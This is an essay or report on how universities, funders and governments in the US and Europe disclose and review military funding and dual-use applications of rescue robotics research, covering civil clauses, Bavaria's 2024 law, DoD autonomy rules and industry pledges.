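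The listed entities come from 13 government lists, most of which exist for other purposes, such as sanctions, export control and forced labour. Researchers on a Pentagon grant for fundamental research also may not use these entities' equipment. This rule affects drone laboratories more than most, because the Chinese drone maker DJI has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2020. The Bonn researchers who navigated indoors with ordinary DJI drones could not have done the same experiment on such a grant. A laboratory that wants this funding has to buy other drones, which will usually cost more.

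Enforcement has become stricter this year. A January memorandum required more annual spot checks and a shared database of risk reviews, according to the Department of War. In August, the department ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties. *Pentagon orders security review of 30 universities* (Combs and Ruthven, 2026) names Iran, Russia and China as the countries in question.

### One professor, six records

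Suppose an American robotics professor leads a team in DARPA's Triage Challenge. DARPA funds the team. A laboratory in Zurich contributes a doctoral student, whose salary it pays itself. An American drone company that sells to the army gives the professor's laboratory a $300,000 research grant. She also spends a month each summer as an unpaid visiting professor in Singapore. The government would learn nearly all of this, and the public rather little:

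| Record and reader | Zurich partner | Company's $300,000 | Singapore post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographical sketch, for DARPA | Only if she has a post there | Only if she has a post at the company | Yes |
| Support form, for DARPA | Only its help with her other research | Yes, with the sum and her time | Only if it brings research support |
| Risk review, for the Defense Department | No mitigation | Not a factor | No mitigation |
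| Section 117 report, partly public | Only if Zurich pays the university enough | No | No |
| DARPA's list of teams, public | Yes | Only if the company joins the team | No |
| Federal award database, public | Only if it gets some of DARPA's money | No | No |

The Zurich student would also appear in the proposal itself, which DARPA reads and the public normally doesn't.

If the Singapore post were instead at a listed Chinese university, the Defense Department would require mitigation even if she had left four years ago, because visiting and honorary posts count as affiliations. If she wanted that university to help with the contest, the department couldn't fund the project without a waiver. If the post paid her and required her to recruit students, it would be a malign talent programme and she couldn't receive the award at all.

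If DARPA didn't fund the team, the team might have no disclosure forms to file for the contest, because the matrix applies to proposals for grants, contracts and similar agreements, and a team that enters at its own expense isn't proposing one. DARPA's *Challenge 2 Teams* lists a similar real team, made up of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Zurich and a company called Jaldi. DARPA doesn't mark that team as funded, and it doesn't publish how much it gives the teams it does fund.

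The company's grant is the item most likely to influence what the professor works on, yet it appears in only one of the six records. If the company were Saab in Sweden, the university would also have to include the $300,000 in its Section 117 report. I can't see why the public has a better claim to know about a Swedish defence company than an American one. Congress probably never compared the two, because it wrote the rule to address foreign influence.

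### Europe's recommendation

The EU has no equivalent of the common forms or Section 117. In its May 2024 recommendation on research security, the Council, which represents the national governments, asks governments to set up advice services, funders to have applicants assess the risks of sensitive projects, and universities to check their partners. The recommendation names no country, so in principle a university should ask the same questions about a partner in the US as about one in China. The Council also notes that in March 2022 the European Parliament called for more transparency about foreign funding in universities (European Union).

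This Council recommendation isn't binding, so a university that ignores it faces no penalty. The Brussels Times' *EU's science diplomacy merges research ambition with foreign policy goals* (2026) explains, in connection with a later recommendation, that Council recommendations have no legal consequences. The Commission reports on progress every two years (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Its first report, *European Research Security Monitor*, gives examples from different countries that a university could copy, but doesn't show how many universities have acted. A planned law on the European Research Area may make parts of the recommendation mandatory, since it is meant to cover research security (SwissCore, *Research security for an open academic system*).

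Sweden relies mainly on guidance. In 2023 the government asked three agencies, including Vinnova, to help universities with "responsible internationalisation", and universities decide how to apply the advice. An older rule is probably more useful for tracing defence ties. University teachers must tell their employer about any outside work related to their subject, whether for a Chinese institute or for Saab. Because most Swedish universities are public authorities, anyone can ask to see the records, although the university can withhold confidential parts.

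The Netherlands has put more emphasis on expert help. Since January 2022, Dutch universities have been able to consult a national contact point about doubtful partnerships, where several ministries share what they know. In 2025 the Dutch government proposed screening people who want to work with the most sensitive technology. This would move the decision from the university to the state, much as Britain's certificate for foreign researchers does.

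### American military money at a drone laboratory in Zurich

Europeans have also argued about military funding from allied countries, which research security rules mostly ignore. In 2013 German politicians and journalists demanded more openness after it emerged that universities were working for the Pentagon. One project at Marburg studied how locusts navigate, as a possible model for aircraft (Naumann (2013), in *War research*).

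The Swiss case is closer to rescue robotics. Swissinfo's *A special relationship* reports that researchers at the University of Zurich took DARPA money for a programme on small, fast drones that could fly themselves through buildings. The drones were meant for both rescue and checking buildings before soldiers go in. Swiss export law exempts basic research, and Swissinfo found that the exemption covered almost every DARPA project at Swiss universities. The Idiap research institute in Martigny, which had worked for DARPA on detecting manipulated video, stopped doing such projects because it considered them too politically sensitive.

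Davide Scaramuzza, who leads the Zurich drone laboratory, was shocked when the Israeli arms company Elbit released a film of Lanius, a small armed drone that flies through buildings much as his do. In Swissinfo's *Swiss researchers warn about autonomous weapons*, he says that the two use similar algorithms but that his laboratory had no contact with Elbit. He also says that the DARPA project was basic research and that the US military received no software, only the results, shortly before publication. The university confirms that it checks joint projects with companies. On this evidence, Lanius and the laboratory's drones are linked only by similar function. Scaramuzza names open publications and staff who move to arms companies as routes that nobody can check.

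The ethicist Marcello Ienca wants researchers to disclose military funding and explain how they handle conflicts of interest (Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s lead in AI drone technology raises ethical questions*). Switzerland has no national procedure for this. In 2021, Ienca and seven other Swiss researchers asked the government to keep life-and-death decisions away from algorithms.

The University of Zurich now receives only about CHF 1 million a year from US government bodies, less than 0.3% of the roughly CHF 362 million in outside funding it received in 2024, according to the Canton of Zurich. Most of the American money seems to be for medical research, because the university told Swissinfo that it gets around $1 million a year from the NIH. Funding from Switzerland's own army is likely to matter far more. Swissinfo reports that the army's procurement office wants to raise its spending on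 university research from CHF 9 million a year to as much as CHF 90 million. Rules about foreign influence wouldn't apply to that money.

### What the public can find out

A fire brigade that lends its training ground to a university has no right to see the professor's disclosure forms, and neither does a student deciding whether to join her laboratory. There are good reasons to keep the forms private, since they contain personal details and research ideas that have not been funded. But as a result, only officials see the best record of domestic defence funding.

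Public award databases provide some of the missing information. USAspending.gov lists US federal grants and contracts with the recipient, amount, agency and a short description, and it includes the larger payments that recipients pass on to partners. Anyone could find the DARPA award in the example there within a few minutes. The EU's project database lists partners and budgets, and its records include the Royal Military Academy in Belgium as a participant in both ICARUS and iMUGS.

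The databases miss money that doesn't come from a government. The Pentagon gave American universities more than $10 billion in research grants in 2024, and Cooper (2026), a student journalist who opposes such work, notes that this figure leaves out money that came directly from arms companies. The NSF's yearly survey shows how much each university spends on research for businesses, but not which businesses. Help in kind is harder still to find because it has no grant number, even when it is worth a lot to the researchers, as Saab's boats and engineers are at Gränsö.

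Foreign defence money can also go undisclosed. Responsible Statecraft's *Scientists at 30 US schools have done military research for Israel* counts at least 70 projects for the Israeli defence ministry, including one at Carnegie Mellon on cockroach-like robots, and says their funding often went undisclosed. The outlet is a critic of American military policy, and missing acknowledgements don't prove that anyone broke a rule. A university doesn't have to list a ministry in its Section 117 report if the ministry pays it less than $250,000 a year.

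A database entry also describes a project at its start, when nobody may know how the results could be used. Vinnova's record of the Aurora Swarm project is unusual because it mentions products and a follow-on order, but it doesn't identify the customer.

Making every company grant public would lead some companies to stop funding research, and protesters might harass the students on a project instead of the people who chose it. A university could avoid most of these problems by listing a laboratory's defence sponsors, without sums or staff names, and showing the list to anyone who joins a trial. For the professor in the example, the list would be one line long. The drone company might object, but it already lets her name it on a form for DARPA, and it presumably doesn't mind people knowing that it sells to the army.

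## How universities and funders review research with military uses

Universities and funders decide whether a research project should go ahead. They mostly rely on committees originally set up for other purposes, such as protecting patients, and a rescue project can satisfy them all without anyone asking which army might want the results.

### What ethics committees examine

Robotics teams are more likely to face human-subjects review, which protects people who take part in a study, than any other kind. If volunteers play casualties at a drone trial, the committee asks whether a drone could fall on them, who will see the footage and whether they can leave at any time.

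Ethics committees seldom consider how research might later be used. American review boards work under a federal regulation, the Common Rule, which excludes "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" from the risks they should weigh. If a board member realised that a triage robot's search software would suit a reconnaissance unit, the board could not reject the study on that ground. The exclusion sensibly prevents boards from blocking research because their members dislike the policies it might support. In Denmark, the committees mainly cover health research, and the Technical University of Denmark treats dual use as a matter for the EU programme's security rules, according to its *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*.

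Many American universities also have a committee for dual-use research, but the federal policy behind it covers only the life sciences. The policy grew out of the dispute over bird-flu experiments, including Ron Fouchier's, and concerns pathogens and toxins that somebody could use to cause harm. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy, but that order was also about biology. A university with such a committee may therefore have none that considers how robot swarms could be misused.

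Germany has tried to extend review to research in every field. In 2014 the DFG, the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up committees on security-relevant research. The committees consider whether somebody could directly misuse a project's results to cause serious harm to people, the environment or peaceful coexistence. A roboticist in Germany can ask such a committee to review a project on robot swarms, an option that roboticists in the United States usually don't have.

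The German committees mostly give advice, which a professor can ignore. Much research also falls outside the word "directly", because an army has to add a good deal to a search planner before it can hurt anyone. And a committee may not regard use by the German army as misuse.

### The EU's ethics form

Applicants to Horizon Europe have to assess the ethics of their own projects. A checklist from Unimore, the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy, includes four questions that matter for rescue robots:

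- Does the research involve the use of AI in a weapon system?
- Does it involve dual-use items, or other items that need an authorisation?
- Could it raise concerns about the exclusive focus on civil applications?
- Could somebody misuse the results?

A team whose quadcopter can fly for 45 minutes could truthfully answer no, yes, no and yes. According to *Guidance note — potential misuse of research* (2024), a team that sees a risk of misuse has to explain it in the proposal and describe how it will prevent or reduce it. The suggested measures include using dummy data, regulating exports and appointing a security advisory board whose members don't manage the research.

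The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) warns applicants that their self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, and that officials can later check whether they kept their promises. Reviewers can also attach conditions before the money arrives, or reject a project on ethical grounds. The EU form therefore has more force than review by most university committees.

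The same guide also covers the European Defence Fund, which can support projects whose purpose is to develop weapons. The guide's examples of projects that raise questions about human participants include "mind/brain control of systems or weapons". The Commission can't treat military use as unethical in itself when it funds so much military work. In the civil programme, the civil-only funding rule excludes military aims, and the misuse question is mostly about crime, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and abusive surveillance. Neither clearly covers a later sale of the technology to a friendly army.

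### Civil clauses

Some German universities go further and adopt civil clauses, which commit them to peaceful or civilian research. The first took effect at the University of Bremen in 1986, and about 70 universities and colleges now have one, according to Goessner (2025), a critic of Bavaria's law against such clauses.

Universities word their restrictions on military research differently. Tübingen's constitution requires teaching, research and study to serve peaceful purposes. A professor there could argue that a drone that deters an invasion serves a peaceful purpose. That argument would be much harder to make at the Technical University of Darmstadt, which commits itself exclusively to peaceful goals and also directs its technical research towards civilian use. Bremen's original resolution rejected research with military uses or aims. If "military uses" meant every possible military use,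 the resolution would rule out research on most of a rescue robot's functions.

Some German universities have civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful purposes. Some of these clauses are in a university's constitution, others are senate resolutions, and a few states have put one into law. Researchers usually judge their own projects first. At Darmstadt they can take an unclear case to the ethics committee, and a university's leaders can refuse to sign a contract. But a professor who breaks the clause usually faces no penalty, and because the German constitution protects freedom of research, it is doubtful whether a university could forbid the project outright.

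There is very little evidence that civil clauses change what people research. I know of no study that tracks universities before and after they adopted a clause and compares them with similar universities that didn't. Counting military projects would be misleading, because a university with few defence contracts has less to lose by adopting a clause. Defence research can also move elsewhere. Fraunhofer FKIE, the institute near Bonn that works on both military and rescue robots, isn't a university and can take work that a university declines.

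The robot that turned the valve at the German chemical plant came from roboticists at Darmstadt, a university with a strict clause, and their rescue work stayed civilian. This is weak evidence that the clause had an effect, because the fire brigade's needs and the civilian funding are enough to explain the project. A better test would use the German defence ministry's records of research contracts. If the ministry's funding fell more at universities that adopted clauses in the early 2010s than at those that adopted them later or never, the clauses probably had some effect.

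### Bavaria's ban

On 23 July 2024 Bavaria passed a law to support the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. It bans universities from limiting research to civilian uses and allows the military use of research results. It also directs universities to cooperate with the Bundeswehr. Originally, it required them to do so whenever the science ministry, at the Bundeswehr's request, found this necessary for national security.

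According to Goessner, no Bavarian university had a civil clause when Bavaria banned them, so an increase in Bavarian defence research since 2024 wouldn't show that civil clauses had been limiting it.

About 200 claimants, including the education union GEW, challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court. On 3 March 2026 they won in part. The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) summarises the result:

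- The general instruction to cooperate with the Bundeswehr stands.
- The duty to cooperate when the ministry finds it necessary is void.
- The ban on civil clauses stands, because the challenge to it was inadmissible.

The GEW union's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026) celebrates the end of compulsory cooperation as a defence of academic freedom. The judges did find a violation of academic freedom, but they did so because only the federal parliament may legislate on national defence. The judgment doesn't settle whether a federal law could impose the same duty.

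The court also did not fully decide whether the ban on civil clauses is constitutional. The claimants argued that the ban takes away a university's right to restrict its own research. *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) explains that an ordinary citizen can't sue over universities' right to govern themselves. No university or faculty was among the claimants, so one could still try to bring this challenge.

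The court read Bavaria's ban on civil clauses as stopping a university from using such a clause to keep an inventor from putting her own results to military use. In the court's view, this gives individual researchers more freedom, and it doesn't entitle the military to use anyone's results. A Bavarian roboticist can therefore still refuse defence work, but her university can't refuse it as a matter of principle for all its researchers.

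### Rules that begin with the weapon

Most government rules on military AI apply to weapons, not rescue robots, so regulators may not catch a dangerous rescue project later.

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. With a few exceptions, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it.

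Suppose the US Navy downloads Tern, the invented program that divides a search area among coastguard boats, and develops it in stages:

1. The navy runs Tern on unarmed patrol boats. The directive doesn't apply, because it excludes unarmed platforms.
2. The navy adds a gun that fires only at targets an operator has selected. The directive's rules on design and testing now apply, but the senior review does not.
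3. The navy adds a mode in which the boats select and attack targets by themselves. The senior officials now have to approve the project.

By the third stage, the student who wrote Tern may have spent years in another career. Even at that stage, some weapons are exempt from senior review, including supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on a staffed base, provided they fire only at objects, such as incoming drones, and not at people.

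In some countries, new weapons also go through a separate legal review. According to Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, the United States has checked since 1974 whether each new weapon could be used lawfully. Sweden has its own delegation for this. Wood and Hamilton want to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development, because a legal problem found late can force engineers to redo everything they built on the faulty part. This seems sensible, but the review would still start at a defence company, after the university has finished its work.

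The American directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks to troops and allies if the department shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The update deadline passed on 3 September. I know of no published replacement, and Wood and Hamilton still used the 2023 review as their example later that month.

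Congress might put the review into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would do this and would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also set up a database of failures and near misses, but it would not bring unarmed search robots under review.

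The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Under that wider definition, search and detection software could come under review, though probably only after an army had connected it to the rest of the chain.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. A staged emergency at a testbed may count as a simulation rather than a real-world test, but a trial during a real search probably wouldn't.

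The EU AI Act classes systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk, so a company that sells a triage robot to a fire brigade will have to meet demanding rules on data, testing and human oversight. The Act doesn't apply to a version made exclusively for an army, but it does cover a single product sold to both.

### A boycott and a pledge

Researchers and companies have sometimes set limits themselves. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the defence company Hanwha Systems. In April Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organised a boycott by more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, who said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

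The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that promise almost immediately, and the boycott ended within about a week. But he also said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, so the promise may not have required the university to change its plans. The centre stayed open, and the promise still allowed it to work on navigation for large unmanned submarines and software that recognises and tracks objects, both of which were among its announced subjects.

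The boycott probably worked because its demand was narrow and KAIST relies on working with foreign researchers. A boycott of every university that works on navigation with a defence company would cover many universities in Europe and the United States, possibly including the boycotters' own employers.

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They promised not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that controls them, not to help others do so, and to check customers' plans when possible. Ghost Robotics, which makes the four-legged Vision 60, did not sign. Another company had displayed a rifle on a Ghost Robotics robot the year before.

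The pledge allows signatories to sell unarmed robots to armies. A Boston Dynamics Spot can look for casualties in a DARPA contest or scout a building for soldiers without violating the pledge. This is a reasonable limit for a manufacturer to set, but it doesn't cover reconnaissance, the military use closest to rescue.

The pledge is harder to enforce after a sale. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on an exercise in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. The company said it didn't sell to the Chinese military. That could be true, since anyone can resell a robot dog. If so, nobody broke the pledge, but it still failed to prevent what it was meant to prevent. I know of no signatory that has formally withdrawn, but the letter set up no inspections or penalties, so the pledge now depends on each company's sales terms and willingness to enforce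 them.

### Who should be able to refuse

Both sides in this dispute appeal to academic freedom. A strict civil clause restricts a professor who wants to build drones for Ukraine, while Bavaria's compulsory cooperation would have restricted a colleague who refuses military work. The Bavarian court's reasoning works well for an inventor, who can do as she likes with her results, but less well for her doctoral student, who wrote half the code and needs her signature to graduate.

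Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, supporters of military research have also argued that it is needed. Wolfgang Fackler of the CSU, Bavaria's governing party, told the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag, that there is no freedom without security. Demand is also growing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to begin operating by October 2027.

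I think there is a strong argument against universities refusing all military research. A democracy that expects to be attacked has good reason to want help from its best roboticists, and a university that forbids them to help leaves the work to people who may be less careful. But this argument justifies helping particular armies with particular problems, not publishing swarm software that any army can download.

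Rescue partners and students complain instead that nobody asked them. The Commission's ethics guide requires a team to tell participants about the aims, methods and implications of the research, and to let them withdraw without consequences. I think the implications include a defence company keeping the data. But the guide defines participants as people who are not on the staff of the project's partners. Firefighters whose brigade joins as a partner therefore lose this protection, as do doctoral students employed by the university, even though they spend the most time on the project.

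It is also hard to say how much responsibility researchers have for what others do with their work. Foreseeability alone is too broad a test, because almost any use of a navigation program is foreseeable if one thinks about it for long enough. It helps to ask as well how specific the work is to that use and how much difference it makes. A team that adds target ranking for a reconnaissance unit is more responsible for the reconnaissance than a team that fixed a battery warning. A new program adds little if free ones already do the same thing.

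Critics of review can fairly object that committees are bad at predicting military uses. A committee in 2007 would have been unlikely to foresee ArduPilot's part in an attack on Russian airfields, and one that tried to prevent every conceivable military use would have stopped a lot of harmless work. This is a good reason to keep reviews short and to repeat them when someone has new information.

### Five points in a testbed project

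I put together the sequence below from checks used in Europe and the United States. No funder or university has adopted it as a procedure.

| Review point | Question to ask | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Who besides rescuers would want this, and would we still do it if they got it? | The lead researcher, the university, and the funder's ethics and security reviewers |
| New partner | Who are its customers, and what will it take home? | The university when it signs, the existing partners if their agreement gives them a vote, and sometimes the funder |
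| Field trial | Does everyone taking part know who will use the data? | The ethics committee if the trial falls under its rules, the owner of the site, and each volunteer for herself |
| Code release | What could a stranger do with this that free software doesn't already allow? | The owners of the code, and the export authority if the release needs a licence |
| Licensing to a company | What may the buyer not do, and how would we find out? | Whoever owns the rights, and the export authority if a transfer needs a licence |

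Suppose Tern's developers follow the sequence. At the proposal stage, they write down that a navy could use the program to hunt mines, and decide that this is acceptable. A year later, a missile manufacturer offers to lend them a boat. This is new information, so they ask what the manufacturer wants in return. It wants the recordings of how the volunteers in the water try to attract attention. The developers could share the boat's engine data but withhold the recordings. If they accept the whole offer, they should tell the volunteers before the trial, while the volunteers can still easily withdraw.

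Code release deserves the most time because nobody can undo it. The team could, for instance, publish the planner but hold back a module that lets the boats run for days without an operator. For larger projects, the question of what to release should come up well before the release date. At CHASS, Linköping University's swarm centre, it would help if concerns raised by the planned work on ethical and legal questions could delay the open-source release.

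A university has much less control over licensing than the table may suggest. In Sweden, academics normally own their inventions, so the researchers who wrote Tern could sell a patentable method to the missile manufacturer over the university's objections. In Bavaria, the university couldn't use a civil clause to stop such a sale. Where the university does own the rights, it can ban weapons use in the licence and require the company to report its military customers each year, but it then has to employ somebody to read the reports.
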